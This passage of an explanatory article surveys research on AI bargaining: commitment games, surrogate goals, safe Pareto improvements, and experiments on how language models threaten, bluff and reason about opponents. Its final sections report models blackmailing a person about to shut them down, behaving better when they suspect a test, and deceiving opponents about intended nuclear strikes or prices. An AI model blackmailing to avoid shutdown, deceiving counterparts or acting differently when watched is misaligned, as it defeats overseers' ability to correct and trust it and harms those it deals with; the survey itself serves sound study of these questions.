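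DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, because they may be wrong about each other until they know each other's programs. Suppose the Baron is 95% sure that the Countess hasn't yet committed to refusing. He expects to gain 4.5 by binding himself, so he does. Meanwhile, she is 95% sure that her commitment will reach him in time. She expects to lose 5 if she commits and 10 if she waits and pays, so she commits too, and they each lose 100 even though both chose rationally.

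The model also leaves out private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a country that could avoid a war by proving its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. A conditional program could disclose the information only to a program that would not exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure under punishment is possible in equilibrium. They wrote in 2023 that existing systems lacked the transparency this requires.

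### The code shown and the code that acts

In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer runs the same files it shows the players. Outside the model, as Kovařík and colleagues note, the other party might hand over fake code or change the real code afterwards. A server that both sides trust could hold and run the programs, but the parties would also need to know that nobody could override its decisions. If the Baron can switch his program off after a refusal, its code is weak evidence that he will carry out his threat.

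Even a bargainer that has another AI's real code may not be able to predict what that AI will do. Oesterheld doubts how much anyone can prove about real programs, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggests treating the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other. Testing the AI instead works only if it can't tell the test from the real situation. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that such tests get harder to build as AIs become more intelligent, because they respond to more details of their circumstances. To find out whether an AI would carry out a threat, a tester would have to reproduce every detail that might affect its decision.

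A superficial check of an opponent's code may be worse than no check. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code, and the winner included those words but defected anyway.

DiGiovanni lists some tools that could make commitments easier to verify. Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, might show whether training produced the promised behaviour. Developers could put strong norms of impartial bargaining into a written specification that outsiders can audit. They could also separate an AI's basic demands from the part of the system that decides when to renegotiate, so others could check each part.

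With these payoffs, evidence far too weak to support trust is enough to make a threat work. Suppose the Baron shows the Countess a program that reveals after a refusal, and she thinks he will stay silent if it is a fake. She should pay if she gives it a 10% chance of being real. Similarly, if she shows him a program that refuses, and he expects her to pay if it is a fake, a chance of just over 9% that it is real is enough to stop him from binding himself. Alice, by contrast, would have to be more than 80% sure that Bobble had shown her the real, honest program before she trusted it with her savings.

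## Can an AI agent be built so that carried-out threats do less harm?

Programs that can read each other's code may still commit to incompatible demands, and then somebody carries out a threat. One proposal is meant to make such threats harmless. The owner of an AI agent gives it an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, called a surrogate goal, in the hope that threateners will target this goal instead of the owner. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016. Baumann named it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

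### Something harmless to threaten

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a business owner who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. His rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on such advertising. She can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

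Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and bring Alice $300, and that the advertising would cost him $1,000. Alice decides whether to bind herself to a threat, and the agent decides whether to give in to threats. With Alice's payoffs first, the original game is:

| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice makes no threat** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Alice threatens to advertise** | (300, −300) | (−100, −1,000) |

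The surrogate goal adds a row:

| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice makes no threat** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Alice threatens to advertise** | (300, −300) | (−100, −1,000) |
| **Alice threatens to burn $100** | (300, −300) | (−100, 0) |

These are Bob's real payoffs. The agent acts as if the last cell were also worth −1,000 to him.

If the agent gives in to 80% of threats, Alice gets $220 on average whether she threatens to advertise or to burn money. Bob loses $440 on average if she threatens to advertise, but only $240 if she threatens to burn money, because failed threats to burn money don't hurt him. He still has to leave the market just as often, so extortion is as profitable for Alice as it was before.

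The Countess could use the same method. Suppose the Baron has a house worth 100 to him, and her agent is built to treat his burning it down as just as bad as the scandal. If he threatens to burn it down, she refuses, and he carries out the threat, the payoffs are (−100, 0) instead of (−100, −100).

Baumann's own example was a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres almost never exist, so an agent that wants to prevent them can otherwise behave normally. But people sometimes burn money for reasons unrelated to threats, and Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his profits campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Baumann suggests a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat, but the agent then has to tell threats from offers, which is difficult.

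### Why Alice has to believe in the new goal

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she thinks the agent minds. If she is 95% sure that it does, and expects it to refuse every such threat if it doesn't, threatening to burn $100 is worth $204 to her on average. She therefore prefers the advertising threat, which is worth $220.

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the target can compensate a threatener for this risk by making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. In this example, the agent would have to treat the burning of about $33 as seriously as $100 of advertising. If Alice were less than about 92% sure of the surrogate goal, no reduction in cost would compensate her, because even a threat that cost her nothing would bring her less than $220.

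If she doesn't believe the agent has the goal, or has never heard of it, she makes her original threat, because the agent still cares about the advertising. Bob is then no worse off than before.

Bob might want to pretend that his agent has the goal. If Alice believed him, she would get nothing by threatening to burn money, but if she saw through the pretense, she would go back to advertising. An agent that really has the goal has a reason to hide it, since others are more likely to make threats if they know about it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Developers could also build the goal into an AI from the start.

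Even a threatener who believes the goal is real might threaten both things at once to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann proposes making the agent's dislike grow with the amount burned, so that Alice can increase the pressure by threatening to burn more instead.

### Giving in exactly as often

An agent that realized that burning money hurts only Alice might refuse more often, which would defeat the purpose. If it gave in to only half of these threats, they would be worth $100 to Alice, and she would return to advertising. If it gave in to 90%, they would be worth $260 to her, Bob would lose $270 instead of $240, and more people would find him worth threatening. Baumann adds that threateners have a reason to punish a change that hurts them, and they would do so by harming something Bob really values.

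If the two threats are equally good for Alice, she may still choose the original one, the advertising. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for her. Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent less willing to give in to the original threat, but this also changes how the agent responds to a threatener who has overlooked the surrogate goal.

Threateners also differ in what each threat would cost them, and the target may not know these costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) gives the target's average gain as

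*p* · *T* · P(θ_S > θ_O)

Here *p* is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat, and *T* is the harm it would do. The last factor is the probability that the threatener would lose less by carrying out the surrogate threat than the original one. If half of Bob's rivals would rather burn money, he gains 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5, or $100.

But a threat that costs Alice less to carry out also weakens Bob's bargaining position. Suppose they negotiate a cash payment under Nash's rule, by which the target pays half the difference between the two sides' losses. If the carried-out threat would cost Bob $1,000, he would pay $450 if it cost Alice $100, and $470 if it cost her only $60.

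The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Alice still loses $100 when a threat fails, so she has no new reason to be reckless. But Bob no longer suffers, so he might set up his agent to concede less. If Alice expected this, she would have no reason to go along with the surrogate goal.

One remedy is to require an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme. A stricter version requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of harmless conflict. Researchers haven't settled which test is necessary. Either way, there is a case for adopting the surrogate goal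 before making any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent already wants to avoid the surrogate threat when it sets its demands.

### A chain of surrogate goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and, according to Baumann, thought it would fail. Once the agent wants to prevent money from being burned, it has the same reason to protect this new goal with another surrogate, and then to protect that one too.

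The Effective Altruism Foundation notes in a research agenda that each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the target may end up giving away much more. If each new goal cut the amount Alice risks by 10%, she would risk only $35 after ten goals. Threatening the agent would then be worthwhile if it gave in just over 10% of the time, compared with 25% at the start.

Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, although it might later have good reasons to change them. An updateless agent may avoid the problem altogether. It responds to threats to burn money as if it cared about burned money, because this policy is best for its original goals, so it has no new goal to protect.

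### What makes an improvement "safe"

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, and it is safe if this is certain even when nobody can predict how the game will go. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for such changes in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. The payoffs are:

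| | Second country demands the desert | Second country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **First country demands the desert** | (−3, −3) | (2, 0) |
| **First country holds back** | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

If both countries demand the desert, their armies fight. Either could send an unarmed leader instead, but an armed rival would then take advantage, so each country does better by sending its army, whatever the other does.

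The countries can agree to send only leaders and tell their representatives to treat a clash between leaders as worth −3 to each country. The representatives then face the same payoff table as before. If they would have gone to war, the leaders now clash instead, which is actually worth 1 to each country. The payoffs of every other outcome stay the same. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, because otherwise either could gain by sending its army.

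In the formal definition, Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the changed game, and Π gives the outcome that the representatives would reach in any game. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty

where **u** lists the original players' real payoffs, and the inequality has to hold for every player.

"Safe" means that nobody has to estimate how likely war is. This is useful because each country may expect the other to back down, in which case they would never agree on a compromise that was better for both. The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. An agent that gives in less often to harmless threats breaks the second assumption.

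The guarantee is only relative to how the representatives would otherwise have played. Bob might do better with an agent that never gives in to threats. Oesterheld himself has called this a gap in the justification. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies changes to the players' strategies rather than instructions to representatives. For example, two programs might bargain as they otherwise would, but propose a less destructive outcome if they fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each prefers to take part. No agent then ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

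### Promises that others can check

It is hard to prove that a representative has new goals, especially if the representative is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that outsiders can check by watching what the players do.

In one example, two countries dispute a sea route. Each would normally claim part of it, either by announcement or with its navy. Instead, they write "announce" or "navy" on slips of paper and reveal them together, having promised in advance what to do in each case. This turns every original payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2:

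| Slips | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | (2, 2) | (3.2, 3.2) |
| First "navy", second "announce" | (5, 0) | (5, 2) |
| First "announce", second "navy" | (0, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Both "navy" | (−10, −10) | (−4, −4) |

If only the first country writes "navy", for example, they draw lots. The first country has a two-in-three chance of getting the whole route, for payoffs of (8, −1). Otherwise the other country gets it, for (−1, 8). The average is (5, 2). If both write "navy", they toss a coin between joint control and war, which gives the −4. (The published table has −5.5 in this case, which doesn't fit the paper's own formula.) The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the countries should play it the same way, and neither can end up with a lower average payoff than in the old one.

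Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a computer can efficiently check whether a scheme of this kind exists for a given game. If the players instead promise only to give up certain actions, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for all large games.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) measured how often such schemes exist in 350,000 random two-player games. Changing the representatives' goals could produce a safe improvement in 6.4% of the games, and slips of paper could do so in 9.0%. When the players could also promise each other payments, the slips worked in 46.3%. However, about 71% of the improvements in this last group could strictly benefit only one player. Random payoffs may also be a poor guide to real disputes.

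The players can do even better by involving an outsider. Suppose a crash in a game of Chicken would leave the two drivers with 24 less in total than any other outcome. They agree never to actually crash, play the game on paper, and sell a ticket that pays the holder 24 if they "crash" on paper. They also pay each other so that, apart from the ticket sale, their payoffs are the same as in the original game. If each drives straight one time in six, the ticket is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and the drivers share the proceeds. With a willing buyer, this works in almost any game where the total payoff can vary, but the players must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a crash more likely.

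### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The versions date from November 2023 to March 2024, so they are about three years old and several generations behind the leading models of December 2026. The four methods were:

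- **Prompting:** written instructions explain the surrogate goal to the model.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the new version.
- **Three steps with fine-tuning:** the same, but with extra training for the rewriting step.

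In the three-step methods, each step is a separate conversation, so the model that makes the final decision gets no information that the real threat was harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, it necessarily responds as it would to an ordinary threat.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared its probability of giving in to threats to burn money, after the change, with its original probability of giving in to ordinary threats. The score was the average squared difference between these probabilities, corrected for sampling error. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

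Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, and prompting did much worse. This order was the same across the models, but only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, on 69 scenarios with 32 held back for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, so the models should have behaved as usual. The three-step method shifted their choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 points. Prompting shifted them by a little over 5, or by more than 10 if the model had to answer without reasoning first. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions,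 while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests.

The researchers partly shaped the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to prevent both, because neither behaviour would have been useful to match.

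The task was also simpler than real bargaining, because the model could only give in or refuse. Bob's agent, for example, might be able to answer negative advertising with a positive campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The threats were written in advance, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe that the agent had the surrogate goal.

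## How do current AI models handle threats and judge an opponent's rationality?

Besides the surrogate-goal experiment, researchers have let language models make their own threats and tested what models assume about how an opponent thinks. All the models in these experiments are older than the leading models of December 2026, and a few date from 2023 and 2024.

### Guessing what others will guess

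In a standard test of such assumptions, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects everyone to reason this way guesses 22, and one who expects everyone to guess 22 guesses 15. A player's level of reasoning is the number of these steps they take. If rationality is common knowledge, the steps never stop and everyone guesses 0.

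A player who guesses 22 may be unable to think any further, or may be able to but expect the others to stop at 33. Changing the opponents helps distinguish these cases, because only a player who thinks about the opponents has a reason to change the guess.

Kim did this in October 2025 with 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*). Each model played 50 times against opponents described as "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you", with otherwise identical instructions.

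Of the 28 models, 21 guessed lower against AIs than against humans. Their typical median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI. The other seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 whoever it was playing, while the smallest version of GPT-4.1 typically guessed 0.

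Kim concludes that the 21 models rank themselves as the most rational, other AIs next and humans last. There is strong evidence that they rank AIs above humans, but much weaker evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs. Only eight had a lower median guess against models like themselves than against other AIs, though the average guess fell slightly, from 5.4 to 3.7. A lower guess against exact copies also needn't mean that a model considers them more rational, because exact copies would all pick the same number and tie, whatever it was.

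The models also seem to slightly overestimate how rational people are. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that human players guessed about 37 on average in early experiments. In a large group, the best reply to that average is about 25, not 20.

People similarly expect AI opponents to be rational. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a number-guessing game for £3 in groups of three, first against each other and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

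Some of this drop may have come from practice, because everyone played the chatbots last. In one of the four sessions, the students played the human version of the game first. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. Of the eleven students who guessed 0 against the chatbots, six mentioned the chatbots' ability to reason, but four expected them to cooperate by sharing the prize.

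The chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had both guessed 50. Any student who guessed below 50 beat them, so overrating the chatbots did students no harm. Overrating an AI agent could harm the Countess, however, if it threatened her on the Baron's behalf. If she refused because she assumed the agent was too rational to ruin its owner, and she was wrong, she would lose 100.

### Being told and having to find out

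A model that expects AIs to guess 0 may just be repeating a textbook answer. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore changes the payoffs of familiar games and introduces a new one, so that each level of reasoning leads to a different move.

In one of their games, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and asking for 1 less brings a smaller bonus. Someone who ignores the opponent asks for 70. Someone who expects this asks for 68, the next level of reasoning leads to 66, and so on down to 50. A player who knows the opponent's level has exactly one best move.

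Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In half of the experiment they described the opponent's level in words. In the other half they showed the model 30 of the opponent's past moves and left it to work out the level. The table gives the range across the four models of how often they made the best move:

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
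|---|---|---|
| Asking for an amount | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| The same idea with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| An auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 by making demands | 49–88% | under 3% |

The low figures in the middle column are all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually stopped one step too early. The other three models were right at least 71% of the time when they knew the opponent's level. In two of the games, they did far worse when they had to infer the level, even though the past moves gave enough information to do so. The worst results came in the demand game, which is the closest of the four to bargaining.

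This is a bad sign for a model judging a blackmailer, because it won't be told how the blackmailer thinks and will have to rely on a record of past behaviour, as the targets in the chain-store game do. When the opponent's moves showed no strategic thinking at all, the models usually recognised this but still reasoned several steps too far. They did better when they considered, in their written reasoning, what the opponent expected *them* to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 40% of the time when it did this and 19% when it didn't, but it did so in only 6% of trials.

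Dismissing an empty threat also requires reasoning backward from the end of a game. Teo tested an older family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in a ten-round game where four players decide how much to put into a common pot. Each player does best by contributing nothing, and people's contributions usually fall from round to round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, even when Teo told them which round was the last. Teo concludes that these models recall a habitual way of playing each kind of game instead of reasoning through it. But he also cites a study of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round, so not all language models fail this way.

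### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

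The model also publicly announced what it intended to do, and the announcement didn't have to be true. Both sides chose their moves at the same time and saw each other's announcements only on the next turn. An announcement therefore couldn't affect the opponent's current move, but it went into a record that the opponent could compare with what the model had actually done.

Payne counted an action as matching if it was close to the announced one on a numerical scale of violence that the models never saw:

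| | Matched | More violent than announced | Less violent than announced | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 8 of 12 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 6 of 12 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 4 of 12 |

Claude Sonnet 4's mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but most of its nuclear actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later, much as the malevolent senders did in the laboratory experiment on deception. The figures exaggerate the pattern, however, because the most violent actions are the most likely to exceed whatever a player has announced, even if the player has no plan to deceive.

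GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for restraint. In games without a deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. Its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional attack. Gemini noted that its opponent often did not do what it announced, and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes on military targets. The simulation includes accidents that sometimes make an action more extreme, and one of them turned these strikes into an attack on cities.

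Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, but he leaves open whether this was intentional. On that last turn its announcement matched the action it chose, and its written reasons were about avoiding defeat. The surprise may have been a side effect of a deadline that changed what GPT-5.2 was willing to do. For its opponent the result was the same, since a long record of restraint under one set of conditions was a poor guide to behaviour under another. (The games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them about national survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause.)

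Gemini relied on seeming unpredictable. It mentioned unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude Sonnet 4 and none for GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote that its reputation was "a tool, not just a trait". But Payne's instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so the models didn't have to think of the idea themselves. Because all three models played both leaders, the instructions are less likely to explain the differences between the models. Opponents judged Gemini's announcements unreliable more than twice as often as the other models', and Gemini won the fewest games.

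### Did the threats work?

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%, and held steady or escalated after the other 208. Payne writes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but these figures don't show that, because they don't separate opponents who escalated from those who held steady. He also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so it isn't clear whether threats made de-escalation more likely, less likely or neither.

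GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude Sonnet 4 made 34 and carried them out more consistently, but its threats succeeded 29% of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.2's. Actual nuclear strikes made opponents back down even less often, 18% of the time according to the paper's main text and 14% (four of 28) according to its appendix.

The rules of the game help to explain this. On each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the more violent action, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but carrying out a threat could win the game, whereas the Baron only ruins himself by carrying out his. A player who gave in lost territory at once, and several of the stories warned that backing down would invite further challenges. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was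 losing, but in this game that isn't clearly irrational.

The sample is also small, as Payne acknowledges. His most surprising claim about belief is that two players who trust each other's threats may escalate faster. When Claude Sonnet 4 played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But that was a single game. When GPT-5.2 played itself with similar levels of trust, the game lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

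A much larger study suggests that single games are weak evidence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to advise governments in 151 invented situations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises that could escalate, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. The benchmark asked every question five times, and on these crises a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

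The advice also depended on the country, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. As with Payne's unpredictable leader, a model may be acting out what it has read about a role. The models gave one-off advice and faced no opponent, so the study can't show how they would respond to a threat. But a target who predicted an AI's reaction from one earlier case could easily be wrong.

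### Bluffing over the price of rice

Everyday bargaining is a cleaner test because the players' gains and losses are known. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models buy and sell cheap goods such as a bag of rice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played against a copy of itself.

The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never agreed, both got nothing. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit.

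In related models, economists find that the better-informed side should get most of the gains. All five language models showed the opposite. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gains split as follows:

| | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both know both limits | 52% | 48% |
| Buyer doesn't know the seller's limit | 70% | 29% |
| Seller doesn't know the buyer's limit | 32% | 68% |

The opening offers explain this result. About two thirds of the time, a player who didn't know the other's limit opened with a price that the other could not profitably accept. Informed players made more modest opening offers and then conceded more. Ignorance therefore worked rather like one of Schelling's commitments, because it kept players asking for more than informed ones would have.

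An informed player could have resisted by threatening to walk away and meaning it. But the models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials under every condition, so they almost never refused to the end.

Bluffing didn't help the informed side either. GPT-5.2 scored the informed players' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that were misleading but technically true. Their opponents were somewhat trusting but still got the better deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible, and it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two became so aggressive that they earned less in total than the untrained models.

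In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an unfair split gives up money to punish the proposer, much as the Baron would ruin himself to punish the Countess. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models from before 2025. On the whole, the models offered more equal splits than people and rejected fewer unfair ones. In one 2024 study, models that reasoned better came closer to the textbook prediction that a responder accepts any offer.

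If newer models continue this trend, an AI negotiating for someone may need to use a commitment to get the better offers that people get through anger.

An opponent also can't safely assume that an AI will find its best move. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in an auction where a bidder does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, although it usually came close. Bidding correctly in this auction requires no beliefs about anyone else, just as the Baron needs no such beliefs to see that he should stay silent.

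### Threatening a blackmailer with an audit

In 2025 Lynch and colleagues reported that language models in staged office scenarios sometimes blackmailed the person about to shut them down. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) tests whether a counter-threat would stop the blackmail. The researchers added a sentence to the models' instructions giving the probability of an audit as 0, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. They tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, all from 2025.

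The rate of harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, as the stated probability rose. The number also appeared more often in the models' written reasoning. We would expect this from a blackmailer who weighs the chance of getting caught, and the Countess makes the same calculation about the Baron.

However, the models may have been reacting to a sign that someone was watching rather than to a penalty. In a version whose instructions said the scenario was only a test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as it did under a high chance of an audit, DeepSeek R1 improved somewhat, and Claude Opus 4 hardly changed. For Claude Sonnet 4 in particular, it is hard to tell deterrence from a tendency to behave well when it suspects an evaluation.

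The researchers also tried threatening harm to others, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the shutdown of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their rate of harmful behaviour didn't change consistently, so the threats were a poor way to restrain them. The results don't show whether such threats could extort something from a model, because here they were meant to stop it from doing harm, and an extortionist would demand that it do something.

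The audit result is more worrying from a target's point of view. A careful target would discount a number that anyone could make up. Models may have good reason to believe their own operator's instructions, but if an AI agent trusted a number in an outsider's message as much, a blackmailer could push the agent's estimate past the critical probability just by stating a higher number.
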